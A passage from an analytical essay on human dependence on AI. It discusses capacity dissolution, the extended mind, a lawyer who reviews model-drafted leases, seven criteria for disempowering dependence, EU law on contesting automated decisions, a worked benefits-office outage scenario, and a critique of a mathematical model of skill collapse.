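- to give reasons for a result that other people can test;
- to contest results and the assumptions behind them;
- to refuse to use a system, and to rebuild the work without it;
- to take part in the shared activities through which people learn the other four.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption that the imagined AI has no authority to decide which goals count or who must answer for the outcome, which leaves those jobs to people. Someone who thought a sufficiently wise machine should set the goals would not accept this. Yao replies that such a machine would be doing more than executing tasks, because it would be making moral and political judgments. That is correct, but it doesn't show that people must always make those judgments themselves.

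Yao calls the main danger "capacity dissolution", in which work still gets done, perhaps better than ever, but the people who rely on it lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair it. It differs from deskilling because specialists may keep all their skills, and a formal right of appeal may survive too. But everyone in the chain assumes that someone else understands the work. In a benefits office, for example, the caseworkers might assume that the policy team understands an eligibility rule. The policy team leaves the details to the software company, and the company expects caseworkers to report anything odd. A claimant who asks why the office rejected the claim is sent from one group to the next.

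It is not always enough for somebody, somewhere, to keep a skill. Appiah borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who could talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because other people could. We can rely on such people only while they exist and we can find them. Yao points out that a community can preserve a few experts and still leave most of the people affected by a decision with no practical way to get reasons for it or a remedy.

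Capacity dissolution would be hard to measure, but an organisation could look for it without much effort. It could pick a decision at random, ask who can explain it, and follow the referrals until somebody explains it or they lead back to the first person asked.

Yao is willing to let some old routines go. The concern becomes urgent when the work has serious consequences, when others treat the result as evidence of human or institutional judgment, and when the people affected need a way to get reasons, refuse the result or have it changed. A denial of benefits meets all three conditions, while predictive text in a message to a friend raises little concern.

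### If the tool is part of the mind

The proposals so far mostly treat skill as what people can do without the AI. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, gave a reason to doubt this approach. They describe Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens the notebook, and that the notebook is part of his mind.

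"The Extended Mind", by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, considers the objection that real thinking is whatever a person can do anywhere, without props. It replies that portability matters only because it makes a resource reliable, and a tool can be reliable too. An engineer who always wears a slide rule on a belt has it whenever it is needed. Brains aren't perfectly reliable either, since people lose some of their capacities when asleep or drunk.

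If this is right, then taking away Otto's notebook and testing his memory is rather like removing part of Inga's brain and testing hers. The result would show how much he needs the notebook but would be an odd measure of how well he thinks. Clark has since extended the argument to generative AI, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite that work as a reason not to treat unaided performance as the only legitimate benchmark. Nobody would assess a surveyor without instruments, and Yao also warns that making students do every step unaided can punish those with disabilities.

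A language model isn't much like Otto's notebook, however. Clark and Chalmers, quoted in the blog post *Reclaim your extended mind*, list four features of the notebook: Otto constantly consults it, he can reach it easily, he automatically accepts what it says, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that a well-used model lacks the third feature, because people ought to check what it produces. Its answers often lack the fourth as well, since the user may never have seen the information before.

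The objection to unaided tests still stands, because it doesn't depend on tools being literally part of the mind. Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold. An extender adds to what a person can do without requiring them to accept its output automatically. But the person's own ability may waste away, they may become dependent on the tool, and someone may manipulate them through it.

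The extended-mind view makes dependence on tools look natural, but it also makes the power of a tool's owner to manipulate its user look more alarming. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto whose brain is identical to Otto's but who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. They say that he believes this, and so he goes to 51st Street. Now suppose that a company owns Otto's notebook and changes the address overnight. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the company has changed one of his beliefs without persuading him of anything.

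*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the notebook is part of Otto. It argues that systematically disrupting an AI system that someone is actively reasoning with infringes their cognitive liberty, the right to control their own thinking. It also argues that this needs justification even if the system only supports the person's thinking and isn't part of it. A company might well have a justification, such as correcting dangerous medical advice, but convenience would not be enough.

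Reliability isn't quite the right standard either. If someone else owned Otto's notebook, it could be at hand every day for ten years because the owner chose to leave it there. Inga's memory may fail, but nobody gets to decide whether it will work tomorrow. Pettit would say that Otto, unlike Inga, depends on someone's goodwill. Clark shares part of this worry. According to New Scientist, he is concerned that extending our minds into generative AI and other online services makes us vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

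Otto would notice if his notebook went missing, but not if someone changed an address in it, because he keeps the notebook to record what he can't remember. Testing people without a tool can show what they could still do if the supplier withdrew it, which is useful even to someone who accepts the extended mind. It doesn't show whether they would notice if the supplier altered the tool. To test that, researchers would have to give people a subtly altered version. Running an open-weight model on one's own machine would stop the supplier from changing it, though the user still couldn't read through the model as Otto can read through his notebook.

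Even on Clark's view, people have to keep some skills themselves. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", the critical habits people need to decide which outside processes to let into their thinking. Those habits can't come entirely from the system they are supposed to keep in check.

### A lawyer who reviews but no longer drafts

Suppose a lawyer drafted commercial leases for fifteen years. For the past four years, a language model has drafted them, and the lawyer has read, corrected and approved them. A trainee has only ever reviewed the model's drafts. The leases are good, and clients pay less for them. The accounts imply roughly the following about the two people.

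| Account | The experienced lawyer | The trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Situational disempowerment | No loss, as long as the lawyer understands each lease and it does what the lawyer intends | The same test, so no loss yet |
| Fundamental skills | Probably no objection, since drafting leases is a specialist's skill | Some doubt, if drafting teaches reasoning as a first essay does |
| Erosive deskilling | A real risk, unless the lawyer keeps in practice or a colleague still drafts | Nothing to erode, but perhaps no competence either |
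| Governable dependence | Acceptable if the firm checks that the lawyer can still catch errors and take over | Unacceptable if the job includes overruling the model and the trainee can't |
| Capacity dissolution | Depends on whether clients can get reasons and have a lease changed | The firm should show that reviewing still teaches judgment |
| Extended mind | No loss, since lawyer and model together draft well | No loss, for the same reason |

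These verdicts differ more if the story changes slightly. If the lawyer is still excellent but the firm never tests this, only governable dependence gives clear grounds for complaint, because nobody is observing the skill. If the lawyer explains nothing and clients sign whatever arrives, only the clients have lost anything. Yao describes nearly the same case, where a lawyer drafts faster and keeps enough expertise to notice errors, while the client gets smoother service but understands less about the legal choices.

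Suppose the lawyer acts for tenants, and the supplier updates the model so that its leases slightly favour landlords. Before the update, neither the extended-mind view nor the definition of situational disempowerment gave any reason to worry about the lawyer. If the lawyer misses the change, both give serious reason to worry, because the lawyer now has false beliefs about the leases and is unintentionally acting against the clients' interests.

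Many of the accounts disagree because they are about different people. One can consistently think that the lawyer is fine today, the client is badly informed and the trainee will be a problem in ten years. The accounts conflict most sharply over whether it matters that the lawyer would now draft badly alone. Appiah thinks that lawyers who spend months approving a system's drafts get out of practice, and suggests regular drills in which people have to challenge the machine, as pilots train in simulators. On the extended-mind view, such drills look like a waste of time unless the model might fail, change or disappear. Since a supplier can usually change or withdraw its model, the drills seem worth some time, though a firm with a tested second supplier could reasonably hold fewer.

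### Whether checking survives without doing

Nearly all these accounts rely on the lawyer's ability to spot a bad lease. If that ability depends on having written leases and continuing to write them, giving up drafting without losing control is much harder than it seems.

People can judge things they can't make. Restaurant critics needn't be chefs, and many readers can find a hole in a plot they couldn't have written. Appiah expects skill to move from producing work to appraising it, and cites a 2024 study in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. But time spent on assessment doesn't show how well they did it, and programmers in 2024 had mostly learned their trade by writing code. *Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes a new "orchestration expertise" that develops in stages, one of which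 is carefully calibrating human judgment with what the machine can do, but trainees need some judgment before they can calibrate it.

In *Stack Underflow* (2026), an essay on the craft of coding, Jarett Malouf asks how to manage work that one is forgetting how to do. Research on pilots suggests that people may manage such work badly. According to Margondai and colleagues, it found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures. If so, keeping up the physical routine isn't enough to keep control, because supervisors may lose their checking skills first.

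Drafting a document also teaches people to ask what it should contain, which is easy to overlook when reviewing because a reviewer reacts to the words on the page. For example, a lease can read smoothly even if it omits who pays for a new roof. A checklist helps a reviewer find omissions that somebody has thought of before, but not one peculiar to this building.

People who no longer do a task themselves are more likely to remain able to check it if mistakes show up quickly. When a program crashes, even people who couldn't have written it can tell that something is wrong. A badly drafted lease may cause no trouble until a dispute ten years later, so the reviewer gets almost no feedback to learn from.

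Occasional practice might preserve an experienced lawyer's skill, but a trainee still has to acquire it, possibly through a method nobody has tried. Communications of the ACM reports that law professors at Illinois found students who used chatbots more prone to critical errors, but we can't infer from those errors how well the students will later review drafts. A firm could find out more by having one group of trainees draft leases, a second review a model's drafts, and a third review drafts with planted errors and omissions, then receive an explanation of what they missed. If the third group later checked unfamiliar leases as well as the first, trainees could learn to check leases without learning to draft them.

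Firms that don't run such trials may not be able to tell from the quality of their leases whether reviewing alone can train new lawyers. The leases could stay good for years even if it can't, because lawyers who learned by drafting will still be doing much of the reviewing. The firms may then discover the problem only after most of the people who could have taught drafting have retired.

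## Criteria for disempowering dependence, tried on electricity, calculators and language models

A law firm is in a weak position if it has lost its drafters, has never tried a second supplier and buys its language model from one of a few large companies. This example suggests three criteria for disempowering dependence: whether people retain the expertise to do the work, whether they have a usable exit option, and how concentrated the providers are. Electricity does badly on all three. Few households could generate a day's supply. Solar panels and batteries cost thousands of pounds, and a tenant in a flat usually can't install them. A single company generally owns the cables in the street, so even customers who can choose their supplier get their electricity through the same cables.

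This dependence stays ordinary mostly because people outside the power company can check and correct what it does. Universities, equipment makers, regulators and other power companies also employ engineers who know how the grid should run. Faults are hard to hide because the lights go out, and a customer who doubts the bill can read the meter or ask for it to be tested. If the company overcharges, a regulator or ombudsman can order a refund. The company also makes no judgments about what customers should do with the power, and they can even use it to print leaflets against the company.

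People can depend on the same electrical technology and have much less control over it, as happens where a utility ignores complaints or a government cuts off districts that voted for the opposition.

The three criteria go wrong partly because they require the household itself to have expertise, when it only needs access to it. They also count leaving as the only defence, but electricity customers, who can seldom leave, can complain to someone with the power to help. The criteria can also be too lenient. Someone who writes well and can choose among a dozen chatbots passes all three, yet may be unable to tell that the tax advice they just received is wrong.

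### Seven criteria and how to measure them

A fuller list needs to cover the things that protect electricity customers:

1. Retained expertise is skill that remains among people and is sufficient to check the system's work or do it without the system. An organisation can measure it by switching the system off for a day and counting how much of the normal work staff complete to the usual standard. The criterion applies to organisations, professions and countries, and only rarely to each user.
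2. Checkability is how easily a user or inspector can tell that the output is wrong. The indicators are the share of deliberately planted errors that people catch, and the time a check takes compared with doing the task from scratch. It applies to one kind of task at a time, with separate tests for users and inspectors.
3. Contestation is an effective way to challenge an output or policy and have it changed. The indicator is the share of known wrong decisions that appeals reverse before the harm becomes permanent. It applies to the people affected, who may never have used the system themselves.
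4. An exit option is a usable alternative, with the cost and time of moving to it counted. The indicator is how many days and how much money a rehearsed switch takes, with separate figures for moving to another supplier and for going back to work without AI. It usually applies to the organisation that signed the contract.
5. Provider concentration is the degree to which a service comes from few suppliers, or from many that share the same few inputs. The indicator is the largest share of the service that would stop if one company, model or data-centre operator failed. It applies to a sector or a country.
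6. Breadth of delegation is how many stages of a task, and how many kinds of task, people hand over. The indicator is the share of stages at which a person still makes choices that sometimes change the result. It applies to a task first, and then to a person's or organisation's work as a whole.
7. Recovery time against tolerable interruption is the time needed to restore acceptable service by any route, divided by the longest interruption people can bear before serious harm. A result above 1 is a failure. It applies to the service, such as paying benefits, and not to the software.

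Parts of this list come from published work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes observability, authority to intervene and independent fallback capacity among the factors that determine whether people can stop a harmful process. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss the stages of a task and the effort of checking in *The calculator analogy*, and Narayanan and Kapur discuss switching costs in *Up the Stack*. Contestation comes from the republican theorists. The combination of the seven criteria, most of the indicators and the choice of level are a synthesis of these and other ideas, and nobody has validated them as a scale.

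Adding the seven criteria into a single score would be a mistake. Electricity does terribly on exit and concentration, but dependence on it is still ordinary because other protections compensate. It is more useful to check whether people can monitor the system, contest it, and replace it in time. Because disempowering dependence reduces these abilities, the figures also have to be compared over time or with similar organisations. For example, a small clinic that never had anyone able to calibrate its scanner has not lost that ability by depending on the scanner.

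Checkability needs the most care, because a system can do well in its developer's tests and still fail in use. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. It had been trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made cases easy to predict in old records but was useless for warning a doctor who hadn't yet noticed anything.

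Retained expertise can start to fall before a system is in use. Firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to train people for it, which makes the takeover more likely. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The number of trainees would show it sooner than an annual count of people who can do the work.

### Whether anyone could reverse the delegation

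The test of practical reversibility in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* combines most of the criteria. A government department that wanted to stop using an AI system would have to notice a problem, understand it well enough to act, decide what to do and then intervene. These steps can overlap, and the department could switch the system off as a precaution before anyone knew the cause. It would still need a workable alternative.

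*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If a model has spent a month wrongly rejecting applications, switching it off prevents new rejections but doesn't help the families it has already rejected. Other software may also keep acting on the old results. So a department testing whether it could reverse the delegation has to find and reopen past decisions as well as make new ones.

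Backups are another weak point, because two systems that look separate may rely on the same data centre or the same underlying model. Running more copies of the faulty system can even make it harder to stop. The paper's formula for capacity to intervene lists six factors without specifying how they combine, so a department can't use it to tell whether it has enough. It could get a better idea from a rehearsal, by switching the system off without warning the staff, on a quiet day at first, and seeing what they manage to do.

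### Legal rights to contest automated decisions

European law is fairly definite about how people can contest automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, as one might for welfare payments, Article 22 requires suitable safeguards but leaves the statute to specify them.

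The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have an official approve whatever the system recommends. European data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A claimant would still have to find out how much thought the official gave the case.

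The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for benefits. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the data protection law, so anyone relying on either provision will need to check the text in force.

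Article 26 depends on retained expertise, because an office where nobody can decide a claim without the AI will struggle to appoint a competent overseer.

### What calculators did, and what they left to people

In 1975 some teachers feared that calculators would leave children unable to "count if their calculator batteries ever go dead". Voinea and colleagues review the next half-century of research, including four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. On average, using calculators maintained or modestly improved mathematical learning, with no sign of a general loss of skill. Pupils gained most when teachers designed lessons around the calculator instead of using it for drills or for checking answers. They also became more confident and enjoyed mathematics more. Who benefited depended more on good teaching than on access to a calculator.

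In the most relevant finding, pupils who practised with calculators and then took tests without them gained little but did no worse than other pupils. This is close to the comparison needed to tell whether people who lose a tool merely lack a resource or have become less capable themselves, and by that comparison calculators did not make pupils less capable. But most schools went on teaching arithmetic by hand, so this research mainly shows the effect of adding calculators to ordinary lessons. It is weaker evidence about a tool that replaces the lessons.

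Voinea and colleagues think the analogy between calculators and language models is useful but breaks down. They divide a task into input, transformation and output. A calculator handles only the transformation. A lazy student could get a friend to do the other two stages, but couldn't get the calculator to do them. A language model can suggest how to frame the problem, work through it and interpret the result, so a student can hand the whole task to one tool.

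They add two differences. A calculator displays a bare number, which obviously still needs interpreting, while a language model produces polished prose that looks finished. And if the inputs are right, the calculator's answer is almost certainly right, but a sensible question to a language model can get a fluent, misleading reply. They attribute this to the model generating its text probabilistically. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model set to always give the same reply could still give a wrong one. Calculators are easy to trust because arithmetic has agreed rules, against which anyone can check the result.

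In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division, then gave in to public anger and offered one to anyone who asked. Hardly any of those customers could have designed a processor, but they could still monitor, contest and replace this one because an expert outside the company had found an error that others could reproduce.

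Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines, including calculators, took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. If AI takes over the higher reasoning as well, people may have no more complex work to move into. Their concern is whether anyone will pay people to keep doing the higher reasoning, while Voinea and colleagues worry about what a student will be tempted to hand over. A school can address the temptation, for example with a "study mode" that keeps the breadth of delegation small by offering hints and withholding the full answer, but it can't do much about the labour market.

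### The case for continuity

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to redesign factories around the production line and change how they organised and trained workers. A similarly slow transition to AI would give institutions time to adapt.

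Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control of AI, and that controlling it will make up more and more of people's jobs. They favor regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unexpected happens, automatic cut-offs, and designs that make actions reversible. Most of these measures would improve checkability or recovery time without requiring much work from each user. They don't want someone to approve every output, because that would lose most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer would either start approving outputs without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

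Calling AI a "normal" technology in this sense does not imply that dependence on it is "ordinary". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the follow-up to the original essay, explains that normal technologies can be unpredictable and have profound effects, as cars and social media have. The original essay lists mass surveillance and the concentration of power among the dangers of normal AI. Someone could accept the whole theory and still conclude that a particular hospital's dependence on AI is disempowering.

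The theory relies on market forces to discourage badly controlled AI, and on regulation where market forces fall short. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that this works better in some industries than in others. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the car, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. With social media, researchers still disagree about what harm the feeds have caused. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. If so, whether the market helps depends largely on how easily people can check the AI's results. A firm whose AI loses it money will soon notice, but an office whose AI wrongly turns away people entitled to help may see only that its costs have fallen.

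In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. A crane operator can see where the load lands, but Narayanan and Kapur describe AI work whose quality the buyer can't verify even afterwards, as is often true of advice from lawyers and consultants. Buyers of such work have to rely on reputation and trust instead.

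The keynote also contains warnings that fit poorly with a relaxed reading of the theory. Narayanan describes a "black-box temptation" to give an AI agent a task without looking at how it does it. He also describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. His own remedy includes spending about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working, which a professor may be able to arrange but a claims officer with a daily quota probably can't.

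Some critics reject the comparison with electricity altogether. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do work too fast, vast and complex for people to oversee closely, which would make the work harder to check even if every expert kept their skills. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely partly on simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor the more capable ones. This could work well if the two don't make the same mistakes.

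Even if the theory is right, someone has to build the protections. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, instead of tight restrictions on what AI companies can release. They admit that governments have so far done little to build it. Households can depend safely on the grid because regulators, standards and backup generators already exist. The comparison with electricity therefore gives good reason to think that dependence on AI could become ordinary, but much less reason to think it already has.

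### The three technologies compared

The following table assumes a household in a country with a working energy regulator, a pupil with a pocket calculator, and an organisation that uses a language model for office work.

| Criterion | Electricity | Calculator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained expertise | Little in the household, plenty among outside engineers | Most schools still teach arithmetic | Plenty in most professions for now, less certain among trainees |
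| Checkability | Power cuts are obvious, and inspectors can test meters | Anyone can repeat the sum | Good for a program that crashes, poor for legal or medical advice |
| Contestation | Regulator, ombudsman and courts | Rarely necessary | Patchy, and strongest where the law requires human review |
| Exit option | Poor and expensive | Another calculator, or paper | Easy for a casual user, hard once a firm's work is built around one product |
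| Provider concentration | One network in each street | Many makers, and each device works alone | Few leading developers, with open-weight models as a partial alternative |
| Breadth of delegation | Supplies power for any purpose | One stage of a narrow task | Possibly every stage of many tasks |
| Recovery against tolerable interruption | Usually hours, with generators at critical sites | Minutes | Unknown unless the organisation has rehearsed |
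| Verdict | Ordinary | Ordinary | Depends on the use |

The language model column has no single verdict because the same model can help someone plan a dinner and help a council decide who gets housing. Language models differ most clearly from electricity and calculators in their breadth. Breadth isn't a fault in itself, but it lets people hand over a whole task, including framing the question and interpreting the answer, so they can't count on those steps to keep their judgment in use.

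Customers' ability to switch suppliers is also changing. Narayanan and Kapur point out that at least three companies sell leading models that perform similarly, and that software for routing requests makes it easy to switch between them. But the companies are moving from selling access to models towards selling products that hold a customer's documents, memory and working procedures. Meanwhile, staff forget how to do the work unaided and learn skills specific to one supplier. If every team relied on an AI "digital worker", the company could effectively be unable to replace it. Most customers could therefore be stuck with their supplier even in a market with many competing models.

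### A benefits office without its AI

Suppose a benefits office has 40 staff who each decide six claims a day, 240 in all. It then adopts an AI system that recommends decisions, and staff approve them. A few years later the office still has 40 staff and decides 240 claims a day, but only ten of them can decide a claim unaided. Without the AI, the office can decide 60 claims a day, or 25% of its normal work.

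Now the system goes down for 20 working days. During that time 4,800 claims arrive, the ten experienced staff decide 1,200, and 3,600 are left undecided. The trouble continues after the system returns. If the office can decide 240 claims a day and another 240 keep arriving, it never catches up. With *f* as the share of normal work that the office can do by hand and *L* as the length of the outage in days, every later claim is late by

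delay = (1 − *f*) × *L*

which here is 0.75 × 20, or 15 working days. The office would need extra capacity to clear the queue. If it could raise its output to 300 claims a day, that would take another 60 working days.

Suppose claimants can wait ten extra working days before many of them miss a rent payment. The office then fails the recovery criterion, and dependence on the AI is the cause, since all 40 staff could once do the job. The office could prepare in several ways, and the same outage would then have the following results.

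| Preparation | Claims left undecided when normal output resumes | Delay to later claims, in working days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 15 |
| A rehearsed second provider, running after 3 days | 540 | 2.25 |
| An untried second provider, running after 15 days | 2,700 | 11.25 |
| Sampled checks of AI decisions | 3,600 | 15 |
| Rotating manual work, after which 30 staff can decide 4 claims a day each | 2,400 | 10 |

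The second provider that the office has practised switching to almost completely solves the outage problem. The untried one may cost just as much, but it leaves claimants waiting too long. Neither helps the office notice bad decisions. If both providers use the same underlying model, they may also have outages at the same time or misapply the same new rule. The office can still do only a quarter of its work without AI, so although it no longer depends on one supplier, it remains subject to what Illich would call a radical monopoly.

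Sampled checks don't reduce the backlog, but they help a lot with monitoring. Suppose the experienced staff re-decide 12 randomly chosen claims a day without seeing the AI's answer. That is two people's work, or one day a week for each of the ten. If an update causes the system to get 5% of claims wrong, and the checkers recognise every error they meet, they have a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, chance of finding at least one in a day. After five days the chance is 95%. By then the office will have made about 60 wrong decisions, which it must find and reverse. If the checkers recognise only half the errors, the five-day chance falls to 78%.

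Rotation helps with both problems. Each of the 40 staff could spend one day in ten deciding claims by hand, after initial training for those who never learned. In the table, this cuts the delay to exactly the ten-day limit. If the staff on rotation also work without seeing the AI's recommendations, the office can compare their decisions with the AI's and needs no separate sampled checks. More staff would also be able to hear appeals properly. The figure of 30 staff at four claims a day is an assumption, and one day in ten may be too little practice to keep the skill.

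The office would do best to combine rotation with a second provider that staff have practised switching to, and to test its appeals process with planted errors. Managers are most likely to cancel the rotation, because it takes a tenth of the staff's time and cancelling it to meet a target has no visible ill effects until the next outage.

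## Mathematical models of skill loss that is hard to reverse

Whether one day in ten of manual work is enough to keep a benefits office's staff in practice depends on how fast they forget, how fast they relearn, and whether they hand over more work as they get worse at it. Park, Kim and Han (2026) model these three processes with a pair of equations in *The enrichment paradox*. They conclude that skill can collapse abruptly once AI is good enough, and that a society could then need centuries of practice to regain it.

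In one model, a group of people shares one kind of work with an AI and eventually settles into one of two states. In the independent state, everyone is fully skilled and nobody delegates anything. In the dependent state, the AI does all the work and nobody has any skill left. Both states are stable, so the group returns to the state it was in after a small disturbance. For example, if an independent group tries the AI for a week, its members find that they do the work better themselves and stop using it. A dependent group that tries a week without the AI does badly and goes back to it.

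A boundary separates the two states. Two groups that start close together but on opposite sides of it will end up far apart. A more skilled group can delegate more before it crosses the boundary.

### The two equations

The first equation describes how fast skill changes:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

H is skill, from 0 for none to 1 for complete mastery, and D is the share of work that people delegate. Everything before the minus sign is learning, which depends on four things:

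- *a* is the general speed of learning.
- (H + e) makes people learn faster when they already know something to build on. The number *e* is small, and lets someone with no skill at all make a slow start.
- (1 − H) slows learning down as people approach mastery.
- (1 − D) means that people learn only from the work they still do themselves.

The expression after the minus sign represents forgetting. People lose skill in proportion to how much they have to lose and how much of the work they hand over, and *b* sets the rate.

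The second equation describes how fast delegation changes:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + mD]

K is the AI's ability, measured on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others around them delegate. The numbers *g* and *m* set the strength of these two influences.

### When skill holds steady

Suppose a group of caseworkers has a skill of 0.6, and take *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.01 as illustrative rates. Then

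learning = 0.10 × 0.61 × 0.4 × (1 − D) = 0.0244 × (1 − D)

forgetting = 0.05 × 0.6 × D = 0.03 × D

The rates of learning and forgetting are equal when 0.0244 = 0.0544 × D, so skill holds steady when the caseworkers delegate about 45% of the work. If they delegate 30%, they learn at 0.0171 and forget at 0.0090, so their skill grows. If they delegate 60%, they learn at 0.0098 and forget at 0.0180, so their skill falls.

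Skill stops falling before it reaches zero, because people with less skill have less to forget. The break-even share of delegation is about 17% at a skill of 0.9 and 59% at a skill of 0.3. Caseworkers who kept delegating 60% would settle at a skill of about 0.28, and if they later went back to 30%, their skill would climb again. For any fixed share of delegation, there is only one level at which skill can settle, so the first equation alone doesn't make the loss irreversible.

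The trap comes from the second equation. If the two influences on delegation are equally strong, people delegate more whenever the AI's ability (K) plus the share of work they already delegate (D) is greater than their own skill (H). Caseworkers with a skill of 0.6 who delegate 45% of their work will therefore delegate more to any AI with an ability above 0.15. This moves them past the break-even point, so their skill falls, which gives them even more reason to delegate.

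### The simulated collapse

Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation and with the AI unavailable in 5% of the steps. They ran the simulation 50 times at each of 50 levels of AI ability, K. The groups' average final skill was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. The steepest drop was near K = 0.85. The "paradox" in the paper's title is that a better AI leaves people less skilled, much as extra food can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

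They also tested a rule that reserves part of the work for people without AI. With K at 0.9, the results were:

| Work reserved for people | Final average skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that reserving 20% of the work preserves 92% more skill than reserving nothing. This is correct, but groups that reserved nothing kept very little skill. The groups started at about 0.80, and even with 20% reserved they lost most of that. The paper's introduction describes this policy as preserving the majority of human capability, which its own figures contradict. Only the 40% rule gets the group past 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. On these numbers, the benefits office's rotation of one day in ten would achieve very little.

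Unreliable AI has a similar effect to reserved practice, because people have to do the work themselves when the AI fails. In the simulation, skill ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it failed a quarter of the time. Managers could provide the same practice more safely by scheduling it.

### Why 0.85?

The threshold of K = 0.85 depends partly on where people start, not only on the AI. The simulated groups that produced it all began with a skill (H) of about 0.80 and delegated about 10% of their work (D). With the paper's standard settings, delegation rises when K + D exceeds H. At K = 0.85, that sum is 0.95 for these groups, well above 0.80, so they delegate more and end up dependent. For a group that begins with a skill of 0.95 and delegates 2%, the sum is 0.87, which is below 0.95, so it delegates less and less and stays independent. In the paper's supplementary run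 from that second starting point, without random variation, skill doesn't drop until K reaches 1.

Park and colleagues explain the earlier drop by random variation, which can push people over the boundary. But in their equations, the first group becomes dependent at K = 0.85 even without this variation. Park and colleagues also report that the threshold stays between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary rates such as those of learning and forgetting. This suggests that the threshold is not very sensitive to the rates, but it doesn't show the same for the starting point, which matters more for predicting what will happen to surgeons and to first-year students.

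The paper estimates K by dividing an AI's scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts. This ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By this measure, AI passed the threshold years ago. It is hard to say whether the predicted collapse is overdue, because the 200 time steps have no fixed length, with forgetting rates given per session in one setting, per week in another and per month in two more.

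### How much the data support

Park and colleagues calibrate the model to studies of school mathematics, endoscopy, navigation and flying. For each, they set the forgetting rate to the value that reproduces one measured decline over one period. For example, a 21% decline over 12 weeks gives a rate of about 0.02 a week. This method would fit any decline over any period equally well. It also leaves out learning, so it can't show whether learning and forgetting combine as they do in the equation. It provides only a forgetting rate, and does so only if the studies measured forgetting.

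The more ambitious test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with the share of people using the internet standing in for D. The equation fits the scores closely, with an R² of 0.946, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But people can use the internet without delegating mathematics to it. Internet use also rose almost everywhere in those years, so it would correlate with anything else that was steadily getting worse. In addition, the pandemic closed schools before the last round of tests. Park and colleagues accept that the data can't establish a cause. The series also ends in 2022, when hardly any of these pupils could have used a chatbot.

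The close fit is less impressive than it looks. The paper counts only three adjustable parameters in its model, against 16 in a simple exponential decline curve, which needs a separate starting level for each country. But the paper's model describes how skill changes, so it also needs a starting level for each country. If those levels came from each country's first score, they served the same purpose as the extra parameters in the exponential curve, and much of the fit shows only that countries that did well in 2003 still did fairly well later.

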